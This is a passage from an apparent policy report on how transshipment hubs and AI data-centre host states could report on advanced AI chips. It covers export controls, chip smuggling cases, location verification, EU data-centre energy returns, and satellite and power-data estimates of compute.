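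Most of the region's trade-control laws are fairly recent, and governments apply them unevenly, as experts discussed at a conference recorded by Pacific Forum (2021). Thailand's act, for instance, had no visible licensing process in 2023. The entries on chip rules in Singapore and Taiwan come from Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips*, which describes their controls only as similar to Malaysia's and does not name the rules.

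The rule in the last column is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports. It took effect on 19 November and requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because of the risk of diversion. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a guide to the rule by the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the separate requirement for the Emirates.

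Chips for companies with American headquarters can go to the first five countries without a licence, but only if somebody reports the shipment. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that whoever exports, re-exports or transfers the chips must report it. As with the fuel rule for North Korea, permission to trade depends on a report. The BIS rule also warns that countries that "tolerate evasion" could face consequences such as import restrictions or a lower status under American export controls.

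### Silence, thin reports or missing law

Failure to report at all looks like the least likely problem in these hubs. Three of them have reported on all eight North Korea resolutions. Asian states with one of the world's biggest ports have reported on 6.4 of the eight on average, compared with five for Asia as a whole. Some of the reports were prompt. Thailand dated its note on resolution 2397 22 March 2018, the day it was due. Singapore (2019) wrote to the committee about the same resolution one week after the deadline for reports on North Korean workers.

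However, these states may be less willing to report on AI chips than on North Korea. Trade with North Korea is worth almost nothing to Singapore or Malaysia, so a report on it puts little business at risk. AI servers are worth billions, and Megaspeed alone imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware. A government that hopes to attract data centres might not want to publish figures that lead to tighter American rules. But the threat of American penalties also gives it a reason to cooperate that it never had on North Korea.

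Until recently, the main problem was a lack of legal controls, but Malaysia shows how quickly that can change. In March 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the United States had asked Malaysia to monitor every shipment of Nvidia chips. Three months later, Malaysia's trade ministry said that servers with AI chips were not controlled goods under the country's law, according to Fortune (2025). Malaysia already had a general act on strategic trade, but its list of controlled goods did not include these servers. In July, the government introduced a permit requirement for the export, transit and transshipment of high-performance AI chips of American origin, according to Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026).

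Sources disagree about Malaysia's current law. The Rakyat Post wrote in December 2026 that Malaysia admits to having no specific law against the re-export of chips. Both accounts are probably right, because the permit seems to rest on a catch-all clause in the Strategic Trade Act of 2010 rather than on a statute about AI chips. A chip sent from Malaysia to China is an export whether or not anyone calls it a re-export, and customs has acted on that basis.

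Customs officers stopped 72 servers at Kuala Lumpur's airport in June 2026 and another 30 in October. Both consignments were in the free trade zone, where a weaker law might not have applied. Tom's Hardware reports that officials connect the two with at least three more cases and put the total value at over $25 million. That is less than 1% of the $3.2 billion mismatch in the customs records. The comparison is rough, because the seizures happened later and an unknown part of the mismatch has an innocent explanation, but it suggests that officers enforcing the new permit rule have so far caught a small share of the trade.

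The Shanghai rack supports the same conclusion. It arrived in Malaysia in late 2025, when the permit requirement was already in force. If it then went to China without a permit, nobody applied the existing law.

Malaysia could therefore submit a truthful and fairly full report on its chip controls, citing the permit, the act behind it and two dated seizures. That is more than most governments told the committee on North Korea. But Malaysia probably couldn't say how many advanced chips are in the country or who has them. On 30 November 2026 its trade minister asked Nvidia to disclose its Malaysian buyers and share its checks on them, so that the authorities could monitor where the chips end up. The request suggests that the government had no complete register. The permit, as the Associated Press describes it, applies to chips that leave or pass through the country, so it would not by itself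 give the government a list of those that arrive and stay.

In the worked example, H could report the re-exports it had licensed but not the 6,000 chips that stayed. It also would not know about chips that left without a licence. This problem differs from refusing to report or lacking an export-control law, because the government may be willing to report and may have the legal power to stop a shipment, but has never collected the figures.

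In the better-organised hubs, the most likely problem is therefore reports that lack detail. A request for the number of chips in a named city on a given date would leave less room for general assurances. Viet Nam (2018), for example, ended its report on North Korea with a promise to "seriously implement" the resolutions.

Indonesia is the most likely exception in the table, since it may need a law before it can say much about re-exports. Beyond these eight, smaller hubs with no such law would become more attractive as the larger ones tightened their controls, because a trader needs only one open route. But they could replace Malaysia only to a limited extent, because a country that suddenly orders tens of thousands of AI chips without the power supply to run them is easy to notice. In the Super Micro case, according to Engadget, American officials said Nvidia should have noticed that the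 Bangkok company lacked the 100 megawatts of data-centre space its purchases needed, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts of AI data centres. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan in a friendly country was not a warning sign.

### Sales records in place of state reports

One objection is that AI chips are much easier to track than coal or pressure transducers, so a regime might not need reports from hubs. Very few companies make them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei, the main Chinese producer, at less than 4% of Nvidia's output of AI computing power in 2026. The buyers are concentrated too. Five American technology companies held an estimated 71% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. A monitor could account for most of the world's AI chips using the sales records of a few makers and the inventories of a few buyers.

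Some of this reporting already exists. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* tightened the checks that chip factories and packaging companies must make. Factories producing the covered chips must also report to the bureau every quarter, according to Thomson Reuters' *Understanding the New Export Administration Regulations for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*. UN sanctions committees have never had comparable figures on coal or machine tools.

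The objection is right about the first sale. In the example, the maker's records show that 10,000 chips went to H, whatever H reports. But they don't show the 2,500 that went on to J or the 1,500 that went to K, and resale is what a transshipment hub is for. Gigabyte's own records ended with a legal delivery in Malaysia. It could trace the rack because someone found it in Shanghai and Gigabyte had the serial numbers.

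Contracts can help makers learn a little more about where their chips go. Gigabyte's customer had promised not to resell to restricted destinations, and Nvidia had taken an inventory of Megaspeed's sites. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, but by then Megaspeed had probably received most of its chips, and a supplier loses some of its influence over a customer by cutting it off. Makers and assemblers also profit from sales, so they have less reason than a customs service to doubt a large order. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the seller's own people were part of the scheme, so a regime that relied on the company's sales records would have depended on some of the defendants.

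Other suppliers are a smaller limitation for now. Epoch AI expects Huawei's output to fall to around 1% of Nvidia's by 2028 if it can't buy foreign memory chips, which depends on export controls continuing to work. But American records would be no help with Chinese chips, and a binding international regime would have to cover those chips to be acceptable to any country other than the United States.

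The hardest limit is access to company data, because chipmakers treat their customer lists as trade secrets. Nvidia has said it shipped four million chips of its Hopper generation and three million of the newer Blackwell generation up to October 2025, but it doesn't publish where each went. Epoch AI has to estimate sales by model from Nvidia's revenue and typical prices. The US government is better placed to get this data. In May 2025 the Commerce Department requested Nvidia's records of sales to Megaspeed. Malaysia's minister could only urge the company to share its customer list.

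An international body would be in the minister's position unless the United States passed the records on. Using makers' records would therefore mean that the country where the maker is based has to report, instead of the hub. That is a gain, since one willing government could cover most of the world's production, but it would also give that government a great deal of power over what everyone else knows. The North Korea panel had trouble with Chinese trade figures that left out oil, and other states might fear similar omissions in American figures on chips.

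### Checking where a chip is

Location checks could fill some of the gap after the first sale. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), by Asher Brass and Onni Aarne of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes a method based on the time a signal takes to travel:

1. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random message.
2. The chip signs the message with a secret key that only it holds, and sends it back.
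3. The server measures the delay and works out how far away the chip can be at most.

A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server queries a chip and gets an answer after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be no more than 100 × *t* kilometres away, because the signal makes the journey twice. If a server in Kuala Lumpur gets an answer after ten milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. It can't be in Shanghai, about 3,750 kilometres away, but it could be in Singapore, only 300 kilometres away. This would often be precise enough for a regime meant mainly to detect whether chips have left Southeast Asia for China.

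The method works only if the chip responds. A chip that doesn't respond may be in China, but it may also be in a warehouse, broken, or in a data centre that its owner keeps offline for security. Monitors would again have to interpret missing responses, this time from several million chips. Makers would also have to add the feature to chips they have already sold, where that is possible, and owners would have to accept it. Even then, a response shows where the chip is but not who is using it, and the user may be renting it from another country.

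Someone also has to act on the result. If a thousand chips in Malaysia stop responding, neither the maker nor an international body can enter the building. Even a visit can mislead, as in August 2025, when staff checking on Super Micro's buyer recorded 2,107 servers, but prosecutors allege that the real equipment had already gone to China. A local authority that can demand documents, question the owner and return the next day has a better chance of finding out where the chips are. American agents went to Megaspeed with Singapore's police.

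Chip makers' records and location checks would thus let hubs write shorter reports. The hubs could omit most of the general account of laws and agencies that the sanctions committees ask for. The regime would still need them to provide a register of who holds the chips after the first sale, list the re-exports they have licensed, and answer questions when a particular consignment goes missing.

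## AI data-centre states

A data-centre state has to report how the chips on its territory are used. That use goes on for years and can pass from one customer to another overnight while the chips stay where they are. A transshipment state, by contrast, has to report that a consignment of chips arrived at its port and left again, which a customs officer can at least in principle see.

Renting chips abroad takes four steps:

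1. The customer signs a contract with a cloud company, or with a reseller that has leased servers from one.
2. It sends its data and software to the data centre over the internet.
3. The chips run the software, for example to train an AI model.
4. The customer downloads the result.

A trained model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file that can be sent over an ordinary one-gigabit connection in about four and a half hours. Sending it abroad moves no goods across a border, so export-control law written for goods does not cover the transfer, and customs has no shipment to inspect.

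In June 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that engineers from a Chinese company had flown to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives full of training data. Their employer had rented about 300 servers there with Nvidia chips, and the engineers planned to train a model on them and take it home. Even a perfect Malaysian register of chip imports and re-exports would not have revealed this, because the servers never left the country.

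The American rule of November 2026 on remote access requires a licence for chip shipments, because a government can most easily set terms at shipment. Once the chips are running abroad, the host government is best placed to ask who is using them.

### What a host would need in order to report

Before it could answer that question, the host would need five things.

- **A register of sites.** Somebody has to know which buildings are data centres, who owns them and who runs them. Planning offices and electricity companies have most of this information, but often in separate files.
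- **A size threshold.** Without one, every hospital server room would have to report. The threshold also has to add up a customer's use across sites. If it were ten megawatts per site, a customer could rent nine megawatts in each of five buildings and never appear.
- **A duty on operators to identify large customers.** The US Commerce Department proposed one in January 2024. American cloud companies would have had to verify their foreign customers and report those training large models that could be used for cyberattacks.
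- **Access to premises.** Officials need the legal power to enter, count servers and read the rental contracts.
- **Someone who can judge the answers.** An official who receives a figure of 40,000 chips has to know whether the building has enough power and cooling for that many.

Malaysia's chip permit, which covers goods that leave or pass through the country, provides none of the five, and neither would a comprehensive export-control law. They would mostly require new law, which is the responsibility of ministries of energy and communications that have had little to do with sanctions.

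The host's other difficulty is that several parties hold the facts, and some of them are abroad.

| Fact | Who usually holds it | What the host can do today |
|---|---|---|
| Location and owner of the building | Planning authority, operator | Look it up |
| Electricity used | Grid company or utility | Ask for it, if the law allows |
| Number and type of chips | Whoever owns the servers, often a foreign cloud company or the customer | Ask, or infer it from import records |
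| Name of the paying customer | Cloud company or operator | Demand it, if the law provides for this |
| Real user behind a reseller | Reseller | Follow the contracts, possibly into another country |
| What the chips compute | Customer, and in part the cloud company | Very little |

Colocation makes this worse. A colocation company provides the building, power and cooling, and its customers bring their own servers. The company that answers to the host government may therefore not know what is in the racks.

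### Four hosts

The United Arab Emirates has the largest announced plans of the four hosts described here. In May 2025 the Emirati and American governments announced a campus in Abu Dhabi with five gigawatts of planned capacity. OpenAI and its partners said the first 200 megawatts of their part would open in 2026. The builder is G42, an Emirati company whose chairman is also the country's national security adviser. The US Commerce Department said American companies would operate the data centres and sell cloud services from them across the region. The Emirates has no well-known law requiring data centres to file regular reports, and much of the information a compute regime would need would be in American firms' customer files.

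Saudi Arabia's main AI company is Humain, which the state's investment fund owns. Humain said in 2025 that its first two sites, in Riyadh and Dammam, would start in 2026 with up to 100 megawatts each. In April 2025 the Saudi communications regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let a foreign government run a data centre in the kingdom under its home law, with immunities like those of an embassy. If the kingdom adopted the draft in that form, Saudi inspectors would have no right to enter those data centres, and the compute regime would have to decide which state must report on them.

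In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips, on condition that they meet strict security and reporting requirements. Both companies therefore already have to report on their chips, but to the US government.

Malaysia has attracted data centres to the state of Johor, next to Singapore. Its main electricity utility, Tenaga Nasional, tells investors how much power data centres have contracted for and how much they use. In 2025 they had contracted for several gigawatts and used a small fraction of that. These figures show the size of the industry but not whose chips are running. In a trade agreement of October 2025, Malaysia promised to align with American export controls, which again concern goods.

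India had roughly 1.5 gigawatts of data-centre capacity of all kinds in 2025, by property consultants' estimates, and Google announced a gigawatt-scale AI site at Visakhapatnam that October. India comes closest to requiring providers to identify their customers. Since 2022 its cyber-security agency, CERT-In, has required data centres and cloud providers to record each subscriber's validated name, ownership and purpose in hiring the service, and to keep the record for five years. The rule was meant to help the agency investigate cyber incidents. The records could also help Indian officials find out who had rented a cluster, though they don't have to include how many chips the subscriber used.

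### The EU's compulsory energy reports

No country has yet had to report its AI compute to an international body. The closest test is in the European Union, which has required data centres to report their energy use since 2024. The scheme has the same basic design as an international compute regime would: companies hold the information, national governments pass on the duty to report it, and a central body collects the reports.

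The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024) covers every data centre with an installed computing load of at least 500 kilowatts, whether the owner uses it or rents it out. The operator must report the site's name, location, owner and type, as well as figures on how it runs, according to *Specification of the European publication obligations for data centres*, a guide by the law firm CMS. Operators report directly to the European database, or through a national platform if their country has one. The first reports were due by 15 September 2024, and later ones are due by 15 May each year, according to *Energy Efficiency Directive*, a page by the industry's European association, EUDCA.

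The fullest analysis of the results is the European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025), which the consultancy EY and two research institutes prepared. By 20 June 2025, nine months after the first deadline, they had data from 770 of an estimated 2,199 sites (35%).

| Member state | Estimated data centres | Reported | Share | Reported sites over 10 MW |
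|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% | 22 |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% | 16 |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% | 1 |
| Spain | 165 | 42 | 25% | 1 |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% | 4 |
| Italy | 178 | 23 | 13% | 3 |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% | 2 |
| Romania | 59 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| Czechia | 50 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| **EU total (27 states)** | **2,199** | **770** | **35%** | **55** |

Romania, Czechia, Cyprus, Slovakia, Slovenia and Estonia had no usable data. Estonia had sent ranges for three sites instead of exact figures. All 27 EU members have reported to the UN on North Korea at least once, so these six governments are able to write a report. But a foreign ministry can describe its country's laws from its own files, while this scheme required figures from private companies.

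The 35% figure is not a compliance rate, because the 770 sites include 101 below the threshold and the estimated total of 2,199 rests largely on a directory in which operators list themselves, with no reliable information on size. The consultants concluded that they could not determine the scheme's real success rate. No member state could give them the full number of data centres on its territory, whereas a sanctions committee knows which 192 states owe it a report.

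The shortfall was partly due to a lack of national law. Twenty-one member states had not enacted the legislation the scheme required, according to *Remaining EED reporting deficiencies need immediate attention* (Dietrich, 2025), written for the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres. Three had not appointed the official their operators needed in order to use the database. Germany, which had its own law with a lower threshold of 300 kilowatts, did much better than the rest, but its figures also arrived late.

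The colocation problem also occurred in practice. Colocation sites made up 54% of those reporting, and the European Commission study lists missing access to customers' data among the main reasons for not reporting. Contracts often forbid the building's owner from sharing such data. Techzine's *New EU rules stall due to lack of data center data* quotes one of the researchers, Simon Hinterholzer of the Borderstep Institute, as saying that no clear picture of energy consumption had emerged.

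Many of the reports that did arrive contained errors. The consultants judged 76.8% of the participating sites reliable. Some sites reported figures implying that they had run at full load for more than 8,760 hours, the number of hours in a year. The average reported installed load was about 17 megawatts, but average electricity use was equivalent to a steady 2.3 megawatts. The medians were 1.3 and 0.9 megawatts. A few operators probably used the wrong unit, such as watts. Multiplying the average load by the roughly 720 sites that gave a valid load produces a total of about 12 gigawatts. Energy Connects' *EU sets energy standards for data centres amid soaring power demand* gives the same figure for the whole EU in 2025, and a third of the sites are unlikely to account for all of it.

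The scheme would have been of little use to an AI compute regime even with perfect data. According to the consultants, its measure of server capacity was too vague to capture servers built around AI chips. Operators also don't have to name their customers.

### The Dutch returns

Two further deadlines have passed since the first. The second round is best documented in the Netherlands, which published its returns. Uptime Institute's *Incomplete data threatens effectiveness of EED* (2025) counted 104 reporting sites there, 24 more than the year before. Published figures for the number of data centres in the country range from 160 to 289, so between 36% and 65% of them reported.

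The more serious gap was within the Dutch reports themselves, where about 27% of sites gave no energy use. These sites had 48% of the floor space, so they were on average about two and a half times as large as the sites that gave a figure. The largest sites would matter most to an AI compute regime, and in the Netherlands larger sites were more likely to omit their energy use.

According to Techzine's *How much energy do Microsoft and Google consume?*, which draws on the Dutch newspaper NRC, 27 sites left crucial fields empty in their reports, 24 of them American-owned. Google cited business confidentiality, and Microsoft said that its reporting met the requirements. Both may have been within their rights, since the Dutch agency in charge confirmed that companies did not have to give commercially sensitive information in 2024. Since 2025 they have had to provide it, but may mark it as sensitive.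 NRC found that the government had no legal means of demanding the real figures.

Foreign ownership will matter in most data-centre states. *EU's data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, by SOMO, a Dutch organisation that studies multinational companies, notes that American technology firms already own a large part of Europe's capacity. If the Netherlands couldn't get an electricity figure from Google, despite having a capable civil service and the backing of EU law, a smaller host state would probably struggle to get a list of customers.

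Operators also have an argument for not reporting. The Commission promised in the regulation to keep each site's figures confidential, and repeated the promise in February 2025, according to Uptime Institute (2025). But a company may still worry about how national authorities will handle the same figures, which a rival could use to estimate its costs. Uptime Institute's *Coverage and quality concerns persist in EU's EED data* (2026) says that concerns over confidentiality compromised the second round of reporting.

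Journalists object to the secrecy itself. For Lighthouse Reports' *Data Centre Silence* (2026), reporters filed freedom-of-information requests in all 27 EU member states. Many authorities refused because they considered the data confidential or didn't have it, according to TechRadar's *Most data centers are still refusing to say how much water*. Even in the Netherlands, one of the most open states, only 44 of 186 large data centres had a public figure for electricity use.

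In September 2026 the European Commission proposed a label that would give each data centre grades, such as an A for using no more than 1.15 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers, according to National Law Review's *European Commission Advances Data Center Sustainability Ratings* (2026). A one-megawatt site and a 500-megawatt site could both earn that A. Lighthouse Reports' *Why we made a legal filing to the Aarhus Convention Compliance Committee* (2026) argues that such ratios hide the real burden on the grid, and that withholding the figures breaches an international convention on environmental information.

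The journalists have the better argument on energy and water, because people who live near a data centre are entitled to know how much it uses. Confidentiality makes more sense for an AI compute regime, because the reports would be for inspectors, and a public list of every large cluster and its customers would help thieves and saboteurs. But confidentiality has to come with a power to demand the figures. In the Netherlands, the EU scheme kept the figures confidential but lacked that power, and many of the larger sites left their energy use blank in the 2025 round.

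### Would a capable host report?

Irrelevance, one of the three motives for not reporting on North Korea, can hardly apply to a government with a gigawatt of AI chips on its territory. Such a government could still choose not to report because it has ties to a customer or objects to the regime itself.

The most obvious reason for secrecy is competition for investment. Companies can build data centres in many countries, and a host that asks for customers' names may lose the next project to a neighbour that doesn't. It may also have promised confidentiality to win an earlier project. Fieke Jansen, a University of Amsterdam researcher quoted in Techzine, says that the Dutch grid companies could supply the missing electricity figures if the government asked, but that the government lacks the political will. The Netherlands has been short of grid capacity for years, so its government had good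 reason to want the figures.

A government has a stronger reason not to report if its army or intelligence service trains models on a national cluster, because the report would reveal the size of the effort. In the Gulf, the state is also close to the companies that would supply the figures. G42, for example, would in effect be reporting to its own chairman, who is the UAE's national security adviser.

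The Emirates and Saudi Arabia might be expected to report in full because they can't make their own chips and need new ones every few years. Their AI companies, G42 and Humain, could lose their supply if reports were missing, whereas neither the Dutch government nor Google lost anything when the forms came back blank. The North Korea sanctions showed a similar difference, since sellers of fuel had to notify the committee as a condition of trade, but a state lost nothing by failing to submit a general report. A host might even volunteer more than the regime required, to look like a safer place for chips than its rivals.

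This argument is convincing for chips from the United States, as long as Washington makes reporting a condition. It is weaker for an international regime. A host could meet all of the Commerce Department's reporting requirements but send the international body only two pages of general assurances. The United States might prefer this, since the detailed figures give it an advantage. The incentive also disappears if a supplier sells without conditions, as Chinese makers may one day be able to.

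States that host AI data centres would probably report the number of foreign-supplied chips fairly well, if the supplier insisted and agreed to share its figures. They would be vaguer about the data centres' customers. They would be most likely to report nothing about their own AI programmes, where a missing report would also matter most.

### One unreported site of 100 megawatts

A site that draws 100 megawatts gives a sense of how much a missing report could hide. Humain's first two sites are each that size, and the Bangkok company in the Super Micro case was supposed to need 100 megawatts of data-centre space.

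Some of the electricity goes to cooling and other overheads. In the EU returns, total use was on average 1.28 times what the computers themselves used, so of 100 megawatts about 78 would reach the servers. Nvidia's specification for its DGX H100 server gives a maximum of 10.2 kilowatts for eight chips, or 1.275 kilowatts per chip with everything else in the box. The number of chips is then:

100,000 kW ÷ 1.28 ÷ 1.275 kW ≈ 61,000

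A rack of 72 newer GB200 chips draws about 120 kilowatts, or 1.67 kilowatts per chip. The same site would hold fewer GB200s than H100s, but each can do about two and a half times as much computation.

| | H100 servers | GB200 racks |
|---|---|---|
| Power per chip, with its share of the server or rack | 1.275 kW | 1.67 kW |
| Chips, with average EU overheads (1.28) | 61,000 | 47,000 |
| Chips, at an efficient site (1.15) | 68,000 | 52,000 |
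| H100-equivalents, with average EU overheads | 61,000 | About 117,000 |

The result is approximate. There could be room for more chips because servers seldom draw their maximum power, or for fewer because network switches and storage also need power. The European overhead figure comes from ordinary data centres and from the error-prone returns described above, and the figure for a new AI site is probably closer to 1.15.

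Even the lowest figure, 47,000 chips, is more than the 35,000 that the United States authorised for each of G42 and Humain. In H100-equivalents, one unreported site would hold about 9% to 18% of Epoch AI's central estimate for all chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025. A smuggler needs many shipments to move that many chips, but a host could conceal them just by leaving one building out of its report.

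Annual reports would also come too late. At 40% of their top speed, 61,000 H100s would need about five days to perform 10²⁵ operations, the amount of training above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. Under the EU's energy-reporting timetable, a training run in January 2025 would appear in a report due in May 2026, but only as part of the year's electricity total.

### Satellite images and power data

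A host state that did not disclose a large new AI campus would be unlikely to keep it secret for long, because a building that draws 100 megawatts is hard to hide. It needs a substation, a high-voltage line or its own generators, and rows of cooling equipment that usually stand outdoors. Epoch AI estimates the capacity of the largest AI sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, partly by counting and measuring the cooling units. Repeated images can also show roughly when each part of a site is ready.

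The method can miss data centres. A company can put servers in an old factory that already has a power connection, and five buildings of 20 megawatts each attract less attention than one of 100. Ordinary cloud servers also need cooling, so a monitor can confuse cloud data centres with AI ones. Cooling units indicate how much heat a building can remove, which may be well above what it produces in its first year.

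Electricity records measure actual use, and the authorities can collect them without relying on the operator. Only 18 of an estimated 123 data centres in Ireland had reported to the EU, but the national statistics office uses metered data to publish the industry's total, which was 22% of the country's metered electricity in 2024. The Dutch statistics office put its industry's use at more than 5,000 gigawatt-hours that year, Techzine reports, despite the blank reporting forms. A site running constantly at 100 megawatts would use 876 gigawatt-hours a year, over a sixth of the Dutch total and too much for a grid company to overlook.

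But the grid company belongs to the host state, so an international monitor gets its records only if the government hands them over, and a government that wanted to hide a site would withhold them. The host's own officials may not see the records either. Local authorities in North Holland, who decide whether data centres can be built there, didn't know how much power the existing ones used. Sites with their own gas turbines would not appear in the grid's records, though they would show up in fuel sales and thermal images.

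Neither source shows who is using the chips. The cooling units look the same whether a local university, an American bank or a blacklisted company has rented the servers, and a change of customer need not change the electricity bill. Power data can hint slightly at the type of work. In its 2024 paper on the Llama 3 models, Meta described how tens of thousands of chips could start and pause together during training, making a data centre's demand jump by tens of megawatts. Demand is smoother when the chips are serving many separate users. But an operator could smooth the jumps with batteries, and a monitor would need readings every few seconds, which a monthly bill doesn't provide.

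With images and power data, monitors could find an unreported site and estimate its size to within perhaps a factor of two. They would then know which government to ask, and roughly how many chips to ask about. They would need the rental contract to learn the customer's name, and only the host government can send an official into the building to read it.
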